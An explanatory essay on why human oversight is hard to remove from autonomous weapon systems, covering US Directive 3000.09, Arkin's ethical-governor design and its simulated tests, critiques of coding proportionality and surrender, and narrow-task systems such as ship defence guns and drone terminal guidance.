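# Why human oversight is hard to design out of autonomous weapon systems

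## What a human operator contributes to a weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers decide in advance what it will treat as a target, and a commander decides when and where to send it, but no person chooses the particular target it hits.

Armed forces have practical reasons to want weapons that can work without an operator. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for the US Congress updated in March 2026, describes autonomous weapons as a way to keep operating where communications are poor or absent. Drones also take many people to operate. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a single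 small attack drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If software could replace most of that crew, an army could field far more drones with the soldiers it has.

Whether software can replace a human operator depends on what the operator does. Some of that work is easy to overlook because it consists of deciding not to attack.

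### Definitions

People who write about autonomous weapons usually sort them by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks with nobody approving each attack or watching to stop it.

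A person on the loop needs a working link to the weapon, so jamming turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one unless its designers have made it hold fire when the link drops. With that safeguard, an enemy who can jam the link can put the weapon out of action. Requiring a person to approve each attack is more demanding still, because every attack then needs the link, a trained person and some of that person's attention.

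States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. They still differ on whether the term should cover only machines with human-level cognition, and on whether the talks need a definition at all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a settled meaning as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons. CSIS would widen the term to include the software that assigns drones to targets, arguing that the choice to strike happens in that software and the drone only carries it out. The same paper shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". It says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but some pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

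The US military's definition, which is close to the one in the opening sentence, depends on what the person does, however sophisticated the machine is. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous when a much more sophisticated one does not.

### One attack, layer by layer

A commander might send out an uncrewed aircraft for two hours to find and attack armoured vehicles in a set area. The aircraft's software performs three tasks.

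The perception layer turns sensor signals into a list of objects. Each entry has a position, a track (where the object has been and where it is heading) and a label such as "truck" or "armoured vehicle", usually with a score for how well the signals fit the label. The planning layer uses this list to choose whether to keep searching, look again or attack. To determine whether an object is a target, it compares the object's entry with the target profile (the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target) and checks that the object is inside the area and that time remains. The control layer then carries out the chosen action through steering, guidance, release and, if necessary, abort.

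Each handover between layers loses information. The planning layer works only from the perception layer's list, so it cannot account for an object that the perception layer missed, and it treats a mislabeled object according to the wrong label. The control layer receives an action without the reasons for it. Real designs do not separate the layers this cleanly, and some merge two of them in one trained model, but the same steps still have to happen in roughly this order.

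Suppose that every part of the system works as its designers intended, and that an hour into the flight the aircraft passes over a farm at the edge of a village. Its sensors pick up a large tracked vehicle beside a barn. The perception layer lists it as object 14, stationary, "armoured vehicle", with a high score, and lists two smaller objects next to it as "person". The planning layer matches object 14 to the target profile, checks that the farm is inside the area and that an hour is left, and selects an attack. The control layer turns the aircraft, lines it up and releases the weapon.

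An operator watching the same farm through the aircraft's camera might approve all of this, or she might stop it at several points. The vehicle has tracks but no turret or gun that she can see, and farmers and builders also use tracked machines. Even if it is a troop carrier, the two people beside it have climbed down and raised their hands. A house thirty metres away has washing on the line. A minibus may also turn into the lane after she has approved the attack.

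| Layer | What happens at the farm | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software labels the shape by the barn "armoured vehicle" | Doubting the label: it could be a bulldozer |
| Perception, then planning | The list shows two objects labelled "person" next to the vehicle | Noticing a surrender: they have climbed down and raised their hands |
| Planning | The vehicle fits the target profile, the area and the time limit, and the software selects an attack | Weighing civilian harm: the house is close, and this vehicle may not be worth it |
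| Control | The aircraft lines up and releases the weapon | Calling the attack off: a minibus has turned into the lane |

The surrender is hard to handle because it falls between the perception and planning layers. A perception layer could detect two people and even the position of their arms. The planning layer can act on that only if someone foresaw that arm position matters, put it on the list, and wrote or trained a response to it. The operator needs no such preparation, even at a farm she has never seen before, because she knows what people look like when they give up.

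People do not always do these things well. An operator may be tired, rushed, or so used to the software being right that she accepts its label without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The right-hand column lists what a person can add, so a fair comparison with a machine must also account for the times when an operator adds none of it.

### The three legal duties

Most of that column is also a matter of law. The law of war places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack, and each depends on questions of fact that a person or a machine has to answer at the farm.

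Distinction is the duty to attack only lawful targets. These include fighters and military equipment, but not civilians, their property, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The aircraft must therefore identify object 14 and determine whether the people next to it are still fighting. Labelling the object correctly isn't enough, because "armoured vehicle" may be an accurate label for a carrier whose crew has just surrendered.

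Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Here the aircraft would need information about who else is within reach of the blast, how badly the weapon is likely to hurt them, and what military advantage destroying this vehicle would bring. Sensors can help with the first question and a model of the weapon's effects with the second, but cameras can't show the military advantage. A troop carrier matters a good deal if it is leading a column about to cross a bridge, but may not matter at all if it has broken down behind a barn, and telling the two cases apart requires knowing the commander's plan. Even with all the facts, someone still has to weigh lives against military advantage, and the law does not specify how much advantage justifies a given loss of life.

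The duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible care before and during an attack. This includes checking the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, and cancelling when it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or the harm excessive. Meeting this duty means asking what else anyone could check before release and what has changed since the decision to attack. These questions suit software poorly because they concern what is missing from its list of checks. An operator who feels unsure can ask for another pass over the target. A system that gives a wrong label a high score has no equivalent of this doubt unless its designers have found a way to build one in.

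### Directive 3000.09

The governing US policy on autonomous weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, calls the revision the policy's first major update.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and other autonomous systems correspond fairly well to having a human in, on and out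 of the loop, though the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, used "human operator" instead of "operator". The change seems to make little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The uncrewed aircraft counts as autonomous under these definitions, even though a person selected "armoured vehicles", because that is a general class of targets. The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes of targets and particular models of tank. The same airframe could have counted as semi-autonomous if the commander had sent it after one column that a scout had seen that morning and the designers had meant it to attack nothing else. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also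 count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, and an inspector could not always determine it from the hardware alone.

The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of system be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already used the same words. Neither this phrase nor the rest of the directive requires a human in the loop, and the directive sets out how a weapon without one can be approved. Senior officials must review most such systems before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons and adds that a number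 of news reports have said otherwise.

The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding" but not an "appropriate" level of human judgement. In a white paper of August 2018, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgement would suit every weapon and setting. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, credited the directive with recognising the value of human judgement but called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

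The ambiguous wording allows two readings of the aircraft case. On one, the commander exercised her judgement before take-off, when she chose the area, the two hours and the target profile with some idea of what was on the ground. The directive gives this reading some support, because it requires a system to keep its attacks within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator. On the stricter reading, judgement over the use of force means judgement about the force used at the farm, and no one exercised any. Which reading is reasonable depends on how much can happen in two hours that the commander could not have foreseen. In a village, quite a lot can change in that time.

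Other governments use different words for the same gap. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, lists several. The United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles include appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control". The phrase is contested, but it roughly means that a person has enough information, time and authority to answer for an attack.

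US officials describe a stricter practice than their policy requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." An April 2026 targeting doctrine, which anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor, had prompted the question. The official's statement may well be accurate, but it describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking its own directive.

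The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum gives mixed hints about what will change. It attributes delays in the military's use of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that it must be possible to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not specify who does the monitoring or how quickly, or whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" should stay. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill, also on 5 June, that would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive,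 and a Senate draft goes into more detail. The association thought the passage of either set of rules uncertain.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, which fits the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026). No issued update has turned up in public sources dated up to 2 December, though one could still exist. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but that notification doesn't make the change public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the one to use.

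The Pentagon is building the organisation that would use such weapons without waiting for a revised directive. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is to reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January. The milestones she lists do not include a revised directive.

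The official texts leave open how much of the operator's work at the farm a machine may take over, and there are four competing views. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an ethical governor, a software layer that would check each lethal action against explicit legal and ethical rules and block any that failed. Others would limit the target, place and time so tightly that a person could make all the judgements before launch. A more recent view is that learned systems, including foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), could eventually make these judgements themselves. The fourth is that a person must decide whether to attack, however good the machine becomes.

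## The view that a rule-checking layer can replace the operator

Arkin developed the ethical governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army Research Office. He set out the design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and published a book on it in 2009. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the Army, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. Its limits would come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and against whom its members may fire. The conclusion of the 2007 report, reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), calls the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

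Arkin's argument starts from how soldiers behave. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a second or two to decide whether to fire, and he may die if he waits. Another soldier may want revenge for a friend killed that morning. Arkin argues that a machine has neither reason to fire. Because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold fire and go closer to find out who is in the car, even at the risk of being destroyed. He also thinks a machine could avoid the tendency of people under stress to explain away whatever does not fit what they expected to see. He claims only that such a machine might break the law of war less often than soldiers do, not that it would be perfect. He told the Army that robots could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

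A machine's lack of fear helps only if the military lets it take the risk. An aircraft that circles back for a closer look is easier to shoot down, and a force running out of aircraft may choose settings that protect the ones it has left.

### The four parts of the design

Arkin's design has four parts, and the governor is only one of them.

Arkin's design keeps a human operator, but her part comes mostly before take-off. Before the mission, a responsibility advisor tells her which rules will apply and that she will answer for the results. The system cannot use lethal force until someone has accepted that responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of the advisor and discusses what happens when an operator overrides the system.

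During the mission, ethical behavioural control limits what the planning layer can propose. Designers write the limits into each behaviour from the start, so the routine for attacking vehicles, for example, never proposes attacking a vehicle outside the permitted area.

The ethical governor sits between the planning layer and the control layer. It checks every lethal action that the planning layer proposes and either allows it or replaces it with a non-lethal one. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within bounds. Because it is a separate component, engineers could add it to a machine whose planning layer nobody has shown to be safe. The separation also means the governor cannot observe the scene independently.

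The ethical adaptor works after an attack. It keeps a running number, which Arkin calls guilt, and raises it when an attack does more harm than the system had estimated. As the number rises, the system loses the use of some or all of its weapons for the rest of the mission. The adaptor can only tighten the limits, which is a sensible precaution, but it does nothing until someone has been hurt. It also depends on the perception layer to detect the harm, so if the sensors miss a family in a house, harm to them doesn't raise the number.

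### The decision rule

The governor stores each rule as a logical formula that is true or false for a proposed attack. A prohibition describes a forbidden kind of attack, such as one on a target outside the mission area. An obligation describes a kind of attack that the mission's rules of engagement require, such as one on an enemy convoy.

Let F be the set of prohibitions in force and O the set of obligations. Let λ be the perception layer's certainty about what the target is, and τ the minimum certainty that the staff have set for the mission. The rule is then:

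> An attack may proceed only if λ ≥ τ, every prohibition in F is false, and at least one obligation in O is true.

If any prohibition applies, the weapon does not fire, no matter how many obligations require the attack. If no obligation applies, it does not fire even at a lawful target. The default is therefore not to fire. This is stricter than the law of war, which permits attacks on lawful targets whether or not anyone has ordered them.

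When the perception layer's score for a label, λ, falls below the threshold τ, the aircraft can manoeuvre for a better look. This is a limited version of the operator's second pass over the farm, because a wrong label with a high score does not trigger it.

When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the planning layer and the operator the rule that caused the block. This is an advantage over a person, who may not be able to reconstruct why she held back, and it gives lawyers a specific rule to review.

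The formulas can use only the facts that the governor receives. Before each check, the governor converts reports from the sensors, the navigation system and outside intelligence into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility". If a rule prohibits attacks near medical facilities but nobody has put the local clinic on the map, the second statement never appears, the prohibition is not triggered, and the attack can go ahead.

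Designers could reverse the rule, so that the governor blocks every attack until some source confirms that no hospital is nearby. Missing information would then stop the weapon, so in a town with outdated maps and half its buildings out of the sensors' view, it might hardly ever fire. A commander would then be tempted to relax the rule.

### Estimating civilian harm

An attack that satisfies the rule still has to pass a check on the harm it is expected to do. Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of this step for a simulated drone. The team gave the software invented figures for how likely each of the drone's weapons was to destroy a given kind of target and how far the damage would spread. They also gave it a military necessity rating from 1 to 5 for the targets.

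The software starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon could destroy the target and rejects any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the damage to buildings and the civilian, friendly and enemy casualties, combines them into a measure called "carnage" in the algorithm, and keeps the position with the lowest value.

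A table then determines whether that much harm is acceptable. Level 1 allows no collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. If the first weapon would do too much harm even from its best position, the software switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapons are left to try, the governor blocks the attack.

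The search stops at the first weapon that passes. It doesn't check whether a weaker one would destroy the target with less harm, though the duty of precautions requires attackers to consider this. It also varies the weapon and the position but not the timing, so if the harm is acceptable now, the attack goes ahead even if waiting ten minutes would leave the street empty. Engineers could probably fix both problems. Neither problem counts against the idea of a governor, but both show how a program can omit part of the legal duty it is meant to implement.

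### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in two scenarios. They set the drone's underlying controller to attack any enemy it recognised, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

In the first scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. The controller proposed attacking them. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, found that a prohibition on attacking near such places applied, and blocked the attack.

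In the other, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack altogether, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys called for it. The search rejected positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The necessity level allowed a low level of harm, so the governor permitted the attack.

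These results show that the logic works as its designers intended. They are little evidence of how often a governor would be right in a war, because the simulation gave the software information that would be hard to get in battle: the correct identity of the soldiers and the convoy, the positions of the cemetery, the hospital, the apartments and the taxi, and the necessity level. Neither scenario included a wrong label or a building missing from the data. The team stated openly that it was assuming accurate identification of targets, and argued that this would ultimately be possible despite the confusion of battle.

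The taxi is the most revealing detail. The law of war can permit an attack that kills bystanders, so the result is not obviously unlawful. But an officer seeing the same picture might have asked whether the taxi was about to drive off, or whether destroying this small convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The program handled the second question with a number set before the drone took off.

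### The farm with a governor on board

The same dependence appears if the aircraft that found object 14 beside the barn carries a governor. When the planning layer proposes an attack, the governor runs its checks, but almost everything it needs for them comes from outside the governor.

| What the governor checks | What it needs at the farm | Who or what has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility? | A record from before take-off | The commander or operator |
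| Is the target's identity certain enough? | "Armoured vehicle", with a score | Perception layer |
| What counts as certain enough? | A threshold | Staff, before the mission |
| Is the target inside the area? | The aircraft's and the vehicle's positions, and the boundary | Navigation, perception and the mission file |
| Has anyone surrendered? | A statement that the two people have given up | Perception layer, if designers prepared it for this |
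| Is a protected site nearby? | The positions of hospitals, schools and the like | Maps, intelligence or perception |
| Does an obligation call for the attack? | A rule such as "engage armoured vehicles in this area" | Whoever wrote the mission's rules |
| How much harm would the attack do? | Who is in the house, and how far the weapon's effects reach | Perception, intelligence and a model of the weapon |
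| Is that harm acceptable? | The necessity level of this vehicle, and the table | Staff, before the mission |

If object 14 is really a bulldozer, the governor cannot detect the error. The identity check passes because the label has a high score, and the governor runs every later check as if the object were an armoured vehicle.

A governor handles the surrender a little better, because Arkin's published algorithm has a branch for a target that has surrendered or is wounded. The system reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This branch would save the two people beside the vehicle if the governor's input showed that they were surrendering, but the input is only a list with two entries labelled "person".

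Those entries still affect the estimate of harm, in a rather arbitrary way. If the software mistakes the two crew members for civilians, the expected civilian harm goes up, which might be enough to block the attack at necessity level 2 and spare them. If the software correctly counts them as enemy soldiers, their deaths add to the carnage figure but not to the civilian harm, and the attack looks more acceptable.

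Whether the minibus can affect the governor's result depends on when the sensors detect it. The governor repeats its checks each time the planning layer proposes a lethal action, so detecting the minibus before the weapon is released can change the result. After release, only the control layer can call off the weapon, if that is still possible.

### Whether proportionality can be calculated

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and persistent critic of Arkin, splits proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will do the least harm once someone has decided to attack. Software can help with that, and Arkin's search is a fair attempt at it. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth the harm. Sharkey argues that a computer can't calculate this because there is no agreed way to measure it.

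Arkin's table leaves the hard problem for people to solve beforehand. A person chooses the necessity level, and a person decided that level 2 goes with low collateral damage. His team stressed that the values were hypothetical, so they shouldn't be read as a proposed standard. But any real table would need values too, and the demonstration shows how loosely they can be interpreted. The team set the targets' necessity at 2, which it described as relatively low when setting up the mission and as moderate when explaining why the attack near the taxi was acceptable.

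The table's treatment of Level 5, the highest target priority, is a more serious problem. A Level 5 target justifies even high collateral damage, and the table has no column beyond "high". Under the legal test, however, an attack on even a very important target can be excessive if the harm is large enough.

The carnage figure has a similar problem one step earlier. To rank release positions, the software has to compare a wrecked house with an injured farmer and a dead enemy soldier. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and the law does not specify this.

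The best reply is that armed forces already do much of this. Military planners use software to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders set levels above which a strike needs more senior approval. A written table can at least be inspected. It also applies the same standard throughout a long night, which a tired officer cannot guarantee. If two officers would reach different decisions about the farm, a table that compromises between their judgments may be no worse than either officer.

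Armies use their numbers differently from the governor, which weakens that reply. When a planner's estimate exceeds the limit, another person reviews the strike and considers what the estimate left out. When the estimate is below the limit, an officer can still decide that the target isn't worth it. With the governor, nobody reviews the strike once the search has found an acceptable option.

The necessity level also becomes outdated. The troop carrier might be rated 4 at the head of its column and 1 once it has broken down, and staff who set the level before take-off cannot know which situation the aircraft will find. They could update the level for each target during the flight, but that would require the radio link and the officer's attention that the autonomous weapon was supposed to make unnecessary.

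### Whether law can be written as logic

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects that the laws of war and the rules of engagement need interpretation before anyone can apply them, and that a program that only matches rules to facts omits that step. A programmer or lawyer has interpreted the rules before the weapon flies, but only for cases in general.

In the cemetery scenario, the prototype's memory holds two different versions of the rule. The description in ordinary language forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. The logical formula, which the software uses, forbids attacks on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. The soldiers at the funeral were not cultural property, and the law that protects a monument doesn't automatically protect every soldier who stands next to it. Whoever wrote the formula decided to extend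 the protection to nearby targets, and also had to decide what distance counts as near.

In this case the change made the weapon more cautious, which many people would welcome. But the programmer could have coded the rule differently, and no one reading the plain-language description would have noticed. The operator sees that description in the responsibility advisor before she accepts responsibility, so she would be agreeing to a rule that the machine does not quite follow.

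Arkin replies that many of the rules are simpler than the critics suggest. He told Weng, in an interview for the website Robohub, that much of his group's work had relied on basic predicate logic, and that the logic need not be deep because the rules are so often explicit. This is convincing for many of them. "Do not attack outside this boundary" needs little interpretation, and neither does a list of hospitals and their positions. A machine may well follow such rules more reliably than a pilot under fire.

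This view is much less convincing for surrender. The law protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and people do that by raising their hands, dropping their rifles, waving a shirt or walking slowly towards the enemy. Designers can list these actions, but a short list misses people who surrender in other ways, and a long one blocks attacks on soldiers who are only stretching or signalling to each other. An operator can recognise a surrender that nobody described to her, even though she has no complete list either.

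### Who controls the rules

An explicit set of rules has the advantage that lawyers can read and correct it, but the same openness lets someone else rewrite it. The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield made this point in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, using robots with a more general kind of ethical layer. They made small changes to the software that turned a helpful robot into a competitive one, and then into an aggressive one. A robot that can work out what is good for someone also works out what would harm them in the process. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering can't prevent this kind of misuse, and that laws and institutions have to.

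For a weapon, the more likely danger is that an army under pressure would switch off a rule that kept it from attacking targets. The governor is less likely to become a tool of aggression, since the weapon can already do harm without it. Arkin's design allows for overrides, and each constraint carries a flag showing whether it is active. As a protection, he made changes to the stored law of war require special "two-key" permission. He also told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

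These measures would work against a single reckless officer but would do little against a government that had decided to fight by looser rules, because it would appoint the lawyers and the holders of both keys. Governments can also give soldiers unlawful orders, but soldiers sometimes refuse, whereas a changed rule takes effect in every aircraft at once. In Arkin's survey for the Army, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. A governor allows such refusals only for orders that its owners have chosen to forbid.

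### What became of the idea

The Army project ended in 2009, and it is unclear how far the Pentagon took the design. Arkin told Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback", though officials were still talking to him. He told Weng that the same framework should also work for service robots, such as those that look after people.

More recent work on military ethics and software has tended to place the check outside the weapon's own rules. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to take it on. Such a measurement helps people decide whether to send a weapon, whereas Arkin's governor would act after they had sent it. The White House memorandum of June 2026 emphasises monitoring and corrective action.

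The limits on time and area that the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires may be the closest thing to an official governor. These limits are prohibitions of the kind that Arkin's logic handles best, but checking them is very different from judging whether harm would be excessive.

### Narrow missions and the comparison with soldiers

Arkin accepts much of this criticism. He has in mind robots that work alongside soldiers on specialised missions, such as clearing a building or dealing with a sniper, rather than replace soldiers in general. These missions would be in wars between armies where few civilians are present. He has also supported a pause in fielding such weapons until they meet a high enough standard, but he opposes a permanent ban. In the title of a 2015 article listed on Georgia Tech's page *Ronald Craig Arkin*, he calls a ban premature because robots could reduce civilian casualties.

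The restriction helps him a great deal. With few civilians about, the estimate of harm rarely changes the decision, and with one kind of target, the perception layer has fewer things to tell apart. But if planners have already chosen a place with no houses, farmers or minibuses, most of the protection comes from their choice of mission, and the governor mainly has to enforce the boundary. Surrender remains a problem even there, because soldiers can also give up in an empty desert.

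His other reply is that critics should compare the machine with real soldiers, not an ideal one. Real soldiers commit crimes out of anger and kill out of fear, and a later section covers the records of human error. If a governor would lead to fewer unlawful deaths, insisting on a human operator would lead to more, and anyone who rejects the governor because it is imperfect has to explain why those additional deaths are acceptable.

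People may reasonably want more from a machine than from a soldier, though. In Arkin's own survey, 66 per cent favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, whether in open warfare or covert operations. The sample was far from representative. Only 11 per cent of respondents were women, and the typical respondent was an educated young man from the United States or Western Europe who liked technology and robots. Such a group would probably be more lenient towards robots than the general public.

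The comparison also needs figures that nobody has. Arkin's case depends on removing the causes of one group of unlawful killings, those that come from fear, anger and revenge, and a governor would probably do that. But it would also introduce killings in which it correctly applies the rules to a wrong list of objects, and the two demonstrations give no estimate of how many there would be. A fleet of governed aircraft might kill more surrendering soldiers than a human crew would, even if it never took revenge.

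## The view that a narrow task makes the operator unnecessary

Arkin's governor looked most convincing on missions with one kind of target and hardly any civilians. On the narrow-task view, it looked convincing almost entirely because of those conditions. If planners confine a weapon so tightly that almost nothing is left to judge, software's poor judgment matters much less.

A commander can approve all of a weapon's attacks before launch if a careful operator, looking at each situation in which the weapon would attack while working within its limits, would have approved nearly every one. A careful operator would do so for a gun that fires only at missiles about to hit its own ship. The aircraft over the farm would attack a troop carrier leading a column, a bulldozer, and a troop carrier whose crew has just surrendered, and no single decision is right for all three.

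A narrow task avoids several of the governor's difficulties. Nobody has to rate military necessity from 1 to 5 or express surrender as a formula, and engineers can test the weapon against a fairly short list of situations. But people still have to decide how many exceptions "nearly every one" allows.

The view also depends on when an attack legally begins, which lawyers dispute. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, holds that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. If so, the commander's judgement before launch can satisfy the law, provided it covers everything the weapon may do afterwards. Others say the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects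 a target, and by then there may be no person making a judgement.

### The limits and what they replace

An autonomous weapon strikes when something in its surroundings triggers it, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. To compensate, Boulanin and colleagues propose limits on the weapon itself, control over its surroundings, and arrangements that let a person supervise it and step in. Each can replace something the operator at the farm might have done.

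| Limit | What it replaces | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Doubting the label | Whatever fits the profile is a lawful target |
| Area | Looking at what else is nearby | The planners' picture of the area is right |
| Running time | Noticing that something has changed | Little changes before the time runs out |
| No civilians present | Weighing civilian harm | Nobody wanders in |
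| A way to switch the weapon off | Calling the attack off | Someone is watching, with a working link and enough time |

The table does not include surrender. Planners can rule out surrender only by choosing unoccupied targets, such as missiles and drones, though they can make it unlikely by choosing the circumstances carefully.

Restricting the type of target works well for things that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, but badly for a bridge, which is a lawful target only while destroying it brings a definite military advantage.

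Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limiting the weapon is enough on its own in most fighting, because the situation changes too quickly. They think the law requires human supervision in "all but the most static and predictable" settings. The experts at their 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could one day remove the need for such limits. Both sides agreed that, for now, users should control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and its interaction with people.

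### Close-in defence and active protection

Navies have relied on narrow autonomy for decades. A close-in weapon system is a gun or missile launcher that shoots down missiles shortly before they would hit a ship. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), describes how the American Phalanx gun works. Its radar tracks an object, and its software checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed lies within a range the crew can adjust. When several threats arrive together, such systems generally attack the most imminent one.

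The commander decides when to switch the system on and can stop it at any time. While it is on, the software can detect and rank targets and fire at them without human approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in weapons normally operate this way, since they are the last line of defence, but public information was too scarce to confirm it.

None of the three checks identifies the object. This matters little at sea, because very few things other than missiles fly towards a warship at that speed. Air-defence crews also generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the software, so that it fires only in zones they consider safe.

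Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and, in the versions SIPRI counted, fire something at it. All 17 models in the survey can do all of this without a person. According to one estimate Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. A crew member who had to look at a screen and approve each shot would be too late, though the crew can shut the system down. When the Israeli system Trophy protects an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly switches itself off if it loses contact with the remote operator.

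In both cases nearly all the limits hold at once. The target has nobody aboard who could surrender. Stopping it has much the same military value every time, because the target is about to kill the crew. The danger lasts seconds and covers a small area.

The remaining concern is harm to people nearby. By 2017 the US military had never formally fielded an active protection system, partly because many of them fire explosive rounds that could hurt civilians or friendly troops close to the vehicle. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war, but Boulanin and Verbruggen caution that these systems had seen little combat and that little was known about their effects on bystanders.

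Sentry guns have a fixed position and cover a known area, but their targets are people. The South Korean Super aEgis II detects people mainly by heat and movement, and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Its maker, DODAAM, originally intended it to operate entirely on its own. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to unlock the gun and fire it. The company told reporters that every customer used that mode. Evidently, a small, well-known area was not enough to reassure buyers when the targets were people.

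### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drone crews in Ukraine give software a different kind of narrow task. A person picks the target, and the software completes the approach. Many of the drones are small first-person-view aircraft, which a pilot steers using video from an on-board camera. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target on the screen and locks the software on to it. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails shortly before impact. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said that without this help he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

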